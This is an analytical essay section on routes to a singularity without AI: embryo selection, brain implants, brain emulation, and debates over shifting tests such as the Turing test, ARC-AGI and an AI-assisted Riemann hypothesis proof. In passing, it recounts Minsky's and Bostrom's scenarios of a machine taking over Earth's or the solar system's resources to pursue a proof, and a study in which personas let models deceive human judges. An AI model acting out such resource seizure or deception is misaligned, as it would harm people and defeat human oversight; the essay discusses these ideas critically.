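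### Exceptional people without a runaway

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose cognitive abilities are 7 standard deviations above the average, a level he expects about one person in a trillion to reach naturally. His plan doesn't require a runaway increase in intelligence. He believes AI will destroy humanity's future unless such people work out how to build it safely, and that the people alive today can't solve the problem in time.

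Seven standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 205, but that number has no clear meaning, because test makers set the scale by comparing people with one another. Roughly one person in a trillion would score that high, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen's own arithmetic also falls short of his target. If IQ rises by a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of selection, raising an average embryo to an IQ of 205 would take 21 standard deviations of selection, about twice as much as in his example.

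His argument is stronger for a more modest increase, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. About 32 in a million people have an IQ above 160. If a million children each gained 10 points, and their scores kept the usual spread, about 430 would score above 160. A few thousand extra scientists of that ability could matter a great deal in fields where a few people make most of the important discoveries. But people with high scores would still need training, jobs and an interest in research, and many never become scientists.

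Raising human intelligence would not necessarily make AI safer. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) argued that a more intelligent population might be wiser and more likely to build AI safely, but that it might also develop dangerous AI sooner, because the work of building AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe.

Benson-Tilsen admits that his plan is slow but thinks there is probably enough time for it. A former researcher in the field commented on his overview that there might not be time for even one generation to grow up. Shai Carmi, a senior researcher on the 2019 study, is more hopeful than its title suggests. Progress Educational Trust quotes his view that bigger gains, particularly for IQ, might be possible "in 20 years or so". Children chosen as embryos in 2039 would begin their research careers in the mid-2060s, about 20 years after Kurzweil's date for the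 Singularity.

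## Brain–computer interfaces and brain emulation

Electronics could change a mind faster than genetics could, because an engineer can replace a program without waiting for a child to grow up. A brain–computer interface connects a living brain to a machine. Brain emulation would replace the living brain with a computer model of it.

### What an implant reads

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An implant's electrodes pick up spikes from nearby neurons, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements.

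*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man whose ALS, a nerve disease, has left him paralysed and barely able to speak. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Other software uses the same electrodes to detect attempted hand movements and move a cursor.

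The implant therefore reads commands to muscles, not thoughts in general. Over nearly two years, the man used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely correct at the first attempt and fixed another 13 per cent himself.

This system uses AI to decode speech, but the man still does the thinking. It counts as "without AI" if that phrase allows computers as tools. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Elon Musk's company Neuralink has gone further by letting a trial participant use his implant to give orders to the AI agent Grok, which then carries out tasks on a computer. The company has tested this with only one person and hasn't published the system's speed or accuracy. The implant only passes on the man's orders,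 so any superhuman ability would belong to the agent.

### How much data gets through

In 1993, Vinge thought that a brain–computer link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Implant researchers usually report speed in words per minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a method for converting this to bits per second. Each letter of English text carries only about 1 bit because it is easy to guess from the letters before it, so a typist who produces 120 five-letter words a minute transmits about 10 bits per second.

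The fastest speech implant in the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reached 78 words a minute, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man who types by attempting 30 different finger movements. His speed rose with practice from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, while the decoder's design stayed the same. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives Neuralink's own figures for its users.

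| Way of communicating | Reported speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, typing | Up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Speech implant used at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant in the review | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Neuralink, cursor | 8–10 bits per second for several users | 8–10 |
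| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Clear spoken English | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The cursor figures measure how quickly and accurately someone can hit targets on a screen, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Neuralink says an able-bodied person with a mouse also averages 8 to 10 bits per second, and that one of its users has exceeded 10. None of these implants comes near 100 bits per second, yet they have changed their users' lives, so Vinge overestimated how much data such patients would need.

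He also thought that plugging into the optic nerve might provide about 1 megabit per second. Zheng and Meister estimate the nerve's capacity at up to 100 megabits per second, based on a million fibres that each send at most 50 spikes a second, with about 2 bits per spike. Nobody has come close to using that capacity. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on electrode arrays in the eye, every patient was still legally blind. A newer retinal chip called PRIMA, which has only 378 pixels, did better in a 2025 trial, improving the sight of 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year.

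Even a perfect artificial retina would give a blind person only what sighted people already have. Vinge expected adding a new channel to the brain to be "vastly more intractable" than using an existing one. He suggested experiments that would implant electrodes in animal embryos so that the brains could grow around them.

### Kurzweil's merger

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and the added computing power will have multiplied human intelligence at least a millionfold.

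Nobody has built such robots, and the trend in recording from brains is too slow for his timetable. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, it would grow roughly another 225-fold by 2045. The largest recordings in mice now cover about a million neurons. If that number also grew 225-fold, recordings in 2045 would cover about a quarter of one per cent of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Kurzweil could reply that, under his growth law, new methods will beat the old trend, but then his forecast depends on methods that don't exist yet.

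He also has a looser idea of merging. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him as saying that putting human language and purpose into a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are". In that sense, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge, even without an implant. The forecast is then much easier to fulfil, but it is no longer about brains.

### The ten-bit objection

Zheng and Meister argue that a faster connection would make little difference, because people think too slowly to use it. Their estimate of about 10 bits per second comes from many kinds of activity, including some in which hand speed can't be the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so recognising one takes about 65 bits. One record-breaker studied the cube for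 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

The senses take in about a billion bits per second, and nobody knows why so little of this reaches behaviour. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that our inner life is much richer than anything we can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were there at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the work, as saying that "no amount of neural engineering" may get around this limit.

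The number depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for speech when measured by sounds and 13 when measured by words. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 for reading. Even a fourfold difference is far short of the factor of a million that Kurzweil needs.

Another reply is that the limit applies only to deliberate thought. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published this objection, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that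 describing a person's posture ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second, if each of 14 groups of joints can take ten positions. An interface that used this channel might make someone a superb pilot or robot operator, but it's hard to see how it would make them a better scientist.

Angle runs the implant company Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in high data rates, but he is right that extracting a simple message can require a detailed recording. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate with only a few characters. Implants with more electrodes could therefore be more accurate without making anyone think faster.

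The ten-bit estimate also measures only what people do, and they might think faster than they can express their thoughts. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open empirical question but doubts that an implant could output thoughts much faster. Words can become active in the brain without the person wanting to say them, so the user still has to choose and confirm what to send. The brain also evolved to control muscles. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume but have very similar rhythms, perhaps because their muscles work at similar speeds.

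Jiang sees a related problem with uploading skills to the brain. A skilled pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, hearing and years of practice. Copying it into someone else's brain would not make that person's fingers move correctly. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

Ten bits per second might still be enough for a superhuman combination of person and machine, because a short command can start a very long computation. A ten-word request contains about 50 bits, and an AI agent might work on it for a week. But the machine would then do nearly all the thinking, so such a hybrid would be a poor example of a singularity without AI. An implant would also add little if the machine can work from occasional instructions.

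### Whether people improve the machine

Combining a person with a computer is useful only if the person improves on what the computer could do alone. In 1993, Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to find out whether a team could beat either alone.

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which each had a computer's help. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer mattered more than skill at chess.

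The advantage didn't last, because chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a player who overruled the best programs was usually making a mistake. Correspondence players may still consult programs, but most of their top-level games now end in draws. Human judgement made a clear difference for perhaps fifteen years, while people could still see things the programs missed.

Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together usually improved the result when the person was better than the AI, and usually made it worse when the AI was better. Teams tended to lose performance when making decisions and did better when creating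 something, such as text.

A trial with 50 doctors, also published in 2024, shows how this can happen. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, and those who used ordinary resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the second group, so the doctors with access to it gained very little from its ability.

In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them faster. Those tools are now out of date, as are most of the systems in the meta-analysis. People may also learn to work with AI over months, which short experiments can't show. But better AI won't necessarily make people more valuable in teams with AI, since in chess it eventually made them unnecessary.

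### How to emulate a brain

Emulation avoids the slow connection to a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. An emulation must also reproduce the causes of that behaviour inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation, and it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

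The work has four main steps:

1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons connect. People then correct the software's mistakes. The finished map is called a connectome.
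3. **Model the cells.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change with experience.
4. **Run the model.** A computer calculates the activity of the whole network and connects it to a robot or a simulated body, which provides sensations and carries out movements.

In a common model, a neuron is a leaky container of electric charge. Its voltage V follows τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I, where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V drops back. A real neuron is much more complicated, with many branches that can process signals separately, and nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs.

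The wiring map lacks some of the values that the equations require. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but little about their chemistry, which affects how strongly they act. Researchers therefore also need recordings of the living brain, ideally from the same animal they later scan. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such matched data are exceptionally rare.

### From flies to mice

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The map doesn't include the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord. It also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how neurons behave, and it shows the wiring at only one moment in the fly's life.

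That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model in which every neuron follows the leaky-container equation. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it has no hormones or internal states such as hunger. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for plasticity, a network with fixed connections is at the "pure simulation" end.

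In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body and released a video of it walking, grooming and feeding. Some reports called this an uploaded fly, but separate software had to turn the brain model's signals into leg movements, a job the nerve cord does in a real fly. The demonstration shows that a connectome can drive believable behaviour with help from such software, but not that the model contains any particular fly's memories. By 2025, other researchers had mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, so a later model could include both.

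Maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before the scan, its researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the dataset is one of the few that match neurons' activity to their connections. But the sample is about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and the map doesn't follow connections beyond the edge of the cube. People have also checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. The largest human sample is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

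The cost of reconstructing neurons is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 per neuron in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct. The uncompressed images of the brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

Running a simple model would be easier than collecting the data for it. According to the report, simulating a mouse brain would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest AI chips could hold. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons and might need several thousand chips, fewer than large data centres already have. These estimates assume that simple models of neurons are enough.

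A wiring map may not take researchers very far towards emulating a brain, judging by the worm *C. elegans*. It has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, models reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but nobody has built a complete emulation or even recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. One explanation is that the field is tiny, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. More money might speed up progress a great deal, but researchers still wouldn't know in advance which biological details matter.

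### Copies that work faster

Brain emulation, if researchers ever achieve it, would meet the conditions for a runaway better than any other route that starts from people. A computer could save every improvement and copy it exactly. An emulated neuroscientist could study and improve the software that runs her, and faster computers would shorten each round of improvement. She could also test a change on a copy of herself and return to the earlier version if it failed, though the failed copy might be a person who suffers.

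Robin Hanson worked out the economic consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to copy brains without understanding them well enough to redesign them, so emulated people, whom he calls "ems", have ordinary human minds. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person and finishes an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds. If an em has too much to do, it can make a copy that completes one task and then ends or retires.

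Because employers can always copy another worker, wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. Hanson expects the economy to double about every month. At that pace, it would be 4,096 times larger after a year. He thinks the era might last only a year or two on the calendar, though that would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em.

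This is accelerating change on an enormous scale, but better copying alone wouldn't make ems more intelligent. A runaway in intelligence would begin only if they learned to improve their own design. They would have centuries of working time to try, and unlike today's neuroscientists, they could inspect and alter every part of the brain they were studying.

Chalmers counts an emulation as AI because he defines AI by what an artificial system can do, however it is made. Someone could object that an emulation has human intelligence on artificial hardware, since no engineer designed its way of thinking. But an emulation that runs while the original person is still alive is clearly a separate machine mind, because the two immediately start to have different experiences. A singularity that depends on such an emulation therefore doesn't happen "without AI", even on the loosest reading.

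Emulation would probably need AI to get started. AI already does most of the neuron tracing, and language models that write programs arrived before a complete emulation of a worm. If such models can take over AI research, they may start runaway self-improvement long before anyone can scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it.

### Whether the person survives

An em could count as a person instead of a separate machine mind only if the original person lived on in it. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people would survive even changes less drastic than emulation. Fortune quotes her warning that after too many enhancements "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their lives.

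Schneider uses cases like this against the view that a person is simply a pattern of information. Suppose a future scanner could emulate a woman's brain without harming her. She gets up from the table, and an emulation with all her memories wakes up in a computer. They are two people, so they can't both be the woman who lay down, and the one who got up from the table has the better claim. If the scanner had killed her, it is hard to see how her death could have turned the copy into her.

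Chalmers thinks gradual replacement offers a better chance of survival. If surgeons replaced one neuron at a time with an artificial part that did the same job, the person might stay conscious throughout, and there would never be a second person who could claim to be the original. That answers the copying argument, but it doesn't fully answer Schneider's warning about enhancement, because enhancement is supposed to change how the mind works. Her opponents can point out that a person's mind at fifty is very different from her mind at five, and most people think she survived the change. Nobody has found a convincing way to distinguish changes like growing up from changes that replace one person with another.

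Vinge raised the same problem in 1993. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it once was.

None of this would prevent a singularity, because a superhuman mind would be just as powerful even if the volunteer had died in the procedure. But Schneider's objection casts doubt on Kurzweil's hope that people will share in the change instead of being left behind. It might also discourage volunteers, though Hanson's economy would need only a few hundred.

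## Does the threshold keep moving?

Proponents of the singularity accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it, while sceptics accuse proponents of changing the predicted date whenever it comes near. Either charge could be true without the other. Checking them means comparing what people said before and after a machine passed a test, and looking at what became of old forecasts.

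### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." In her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this wasn't thinking.

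People sometimes move the threshold just because they are reluctant to call a machine intelligent, but sometimes because they have learned something about the ability in question. Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person whose job was to do calculations, and quick arithmetic seemed to be a sign of a good mind. Calculators showed that arithmetic doesn't require any other mental ability, so someone can deny that a pocket calculator is intelligent without ignoring the evidence.

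### When a change of test is fair

Two conditions can distinguish correcting a flawed test from evading its result. First, someone has shown that a system can pass the old test without the ability it was meant to measure. Second, critics set the new test before they know how machines will do on it.

Evidence that a test doesn't require intelligence has to go beyond the fact that a machine passed it. A critic who reasons that machines have no intelligence, so any test they pass can't require it, would reject every possible test. Better evidence would be a system that passes the test but fails when someone changes the task slightly. Without the timing condition, a critic could always pick a new test from the things machines still do badly.

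The timing condition also applies to proponents. If they call a result the decisive sign only after it has happened, they are choosing the test to fit the outcome.

### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter similarly guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess.

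Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, but it couldn't play checkers. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips, and grandmasters had helped its engineers judge which positions were good.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. A year later the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison against people like Hofstadter. He agreed with Hofstadter about how the machine worked but disagreed about the word "think", and wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying a plane doesn't fly because its wings don't flap.

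Giving up chess as a test of general intelligence meets the evidence condition, because Deep Blue passed the test without having general intelligence. Many people then turned to the board game Go, which has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's method. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016, nearly nineteen years later.

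The critics had named Go as a test long before anyone knew the result, so they met the timing condition too. In 2016 they could also fairly say that AlphaGo could only play Go. But by then they had chosen a bad test twice for the same reason, and a third board game would have been hard to excuse.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. A machine that fools 30 per cent of judges therefore meets his forecast. At an event in London in June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke imperfect English. Few people took the result seriously, since the disguise excused nearly every bad answer.

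GPT-4.5's March 2025 result comes from a much better experiment, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They registered their plan in advance and recruited 284 students and paid online workers. In each of about 1,000 games, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A judge who guesses at random picks the machine half the time.

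Jones and Bergen told some of the models to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Other models got only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human.

| Machine | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the persona | 56 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without it | 38 per cent |
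| GPT-4.5, without it | 36 per cent |
| ELIZA | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21 per cent |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing what the model knew or could work out. ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. Both results suggest that scores on a five-minute test depend more on manner than on intelligence, which is a good reason to abandon the test.

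Some critics had said so decades earlier. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could give perfect answers without understanding anything, and Ned Block described the look-up table in 1981. They were not changing their standard when they held the same views in 2025.

A harder version of the test also existed long before the result. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, under written rules, that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each of three judges interviews a computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to fool at least two judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. The Jones and Bergen experiment doesn't settle this bet, and Kapor can fairly insist on the full 24 hours of interviews. Someone who accepted the short test until 2025 and only then demanded the long one would have a weaker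 case.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since released two more versions. The third replaces the grid pairs with small video games that come with no instructions.

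| Version | Released | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3: 0 per cent | o3: 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 with far more computing (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: about 3 per cent | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6 per cent (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5 per cent | Claude Opus 5: 30.2 per cent (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 62.7 per cent (September 2026) |

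Replacing the first version of the test was fairly well justified, though a proponent could call it an example of the AI effect. In a 2020 contest, programs that mostly tried huge numbers of simple rules had between them solved about half of the hidden puzzles, so much of the test didn't need the efficient learning it was supposed to measure. Chollet's team had been working on the second version since 2022. When OpenAI's o3 did so well on the first version in December 2024, he predicted that it would score under 30 per cent on the new puzzles, and the released model scored about 3 per cent. However, the foundation published the final set three months after o3's result, so it had some opportunity to adjust the puzzles.

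The case for the third version has better timing but weaker evidence. The foundation previewed that version's games in July 2025, when the best model scored about 16 per cent on the second version. Its main complaint about the second version came later that year, when Gemini 3's written reasoning used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, which nobody had given it. This suggests the model had seen similar puzzles in training, but it doesn't show that the model solved the new ones without reasoning.

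A low score at launch means little, because the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The speed of improvement is more informative. Models took five years to pass 75 per cent on the first version and eleven months on the second. On the third, scores rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in a little more than five months.

Proponents have some room to choose the test here too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports two scores for the model from the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that includes memory features OpenAI designed. OpenAI says its model has saturated the test, but the foundation uses the lower score to compare it with other models.

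In December 2024, Chollet said he would stop making new versions of his ARC-AGI benchmark when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. At that point, he wrote, AGI will have arrived. This criterion applies to the whole series, so releasing a third version is consistent with it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis before November 2026

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function. For any number s above 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

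The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of x, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by less than √x × ln x / 25. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. The limit under the hypothesis is about 1.1 million.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the post in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, but the post cites no earlier statement of this kind. In the best-known earlier mentions of the hypothesis in writing about AI, proving it is an innocent goal that a dangerous machine pursues too far. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine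 told to prove it might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. As Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls, Bostrom described a machine that converts the whole solar system for the same purpose. Neither of them said that a proof would be a warning sign of dangerous AI.

A March 2026 interview with Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, gives better evidence of what the problem meant to mathematicians. In the interview, quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said people prize such problems because solving one almost certainly requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas.

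Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved soon. In May, Howlett's *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on it. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude, asked to tackle the hypothesis, had failed but had improved a related result. Howlett's headline, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, put the failure first. By October, AI had come closer to a solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof, already worked through by human experts, of a weaker statement. It keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but doesn't force them onto Riemann's line.

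### The proof and who has checked it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. In his note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge traces the proof to Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that vanishes (equals zero) several times at each one. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and vanishes ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times.

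Alpöge says he spotted how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied steps that astonished him. In one example he gives, Claude imitated the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. It suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, which is a million lifts when X is a trillion.

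He published the proof only in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The library has 17 million lines. A Lean proof could still fail to establish the claimed result if its author had stated a slightly different theorem, assumed something unproved or exploited a bug in the kernel.

The people who maintain Lean and its main library of theorems, Mathlib, checked for all of this within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four results. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's official kernel and several programs that other developers wrote in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two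 of the checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds details from a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. They also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family known as Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families that number theorists study. The Russian site ixbt.com reported on 22 November that one full recheck by Lean's official kernel was still running, although the joint statement had already listed that kernel. This hardly affects the result, because other checkers had accepted the whole proof.

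A physics student, Jennifer Nielsen, claimed from the first day that the proof had a fatal flaw, and her posts spread widely among people who doubt AI companies. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that, according to experts, the proof has held up.

Mathematicians as a body will take longer to recognize the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so nobody could win before the end of 2028. Its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported on 4 December that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could qualify. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who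 noted that no human, including Alpöge, yet fully understands the proof.

The theorem is therefore about as certain as software can make it. But a proof checker can't establish how much of the work Claude did, and the only detailed account comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* notes that he published it the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, and that he acknowledged people might view the timing cynically.

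### What people said afterwards

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because a brilliant mathematician had guided the process for months. He had already set this condition in December 2024, in a public bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Their list included scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, made with "little or no human involvement". Alpöge's own account of choosing the direction supports Marcus's point about human guidance.

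Marcus is less convincing when he calls the result inelegant because it is 250,000 pages long. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* says that this was the length of Alpöge's failed attempt at a readable version. International Business Times Australia, however, reports that he apologised for a joke about the figure. In any case, the first proof of a theorem is often much longer than later ones, and Alpöge expects a massive simplification.

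Others changed what counts as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people insight and be something they can share and understand. Their publisher introduces this as a "radical new definition", which would fail the timing condition if it appeared only after the result. But the demand that people be able to understand a proof is old. After Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could read the whole argument.

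So De Toffoli and Duede aren't inventing an excuse, but their point is about what mathematicians have gained and tells us little about what the machine can do. If an engineer built a bridge from an AI design that nobody understood, and the bridge stood, the AI would still have designed a bridge. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* similarly proposes rewarding human judgement over the number of results. That may be good advice for universities, but it doesn't make the proof less of an achievement.

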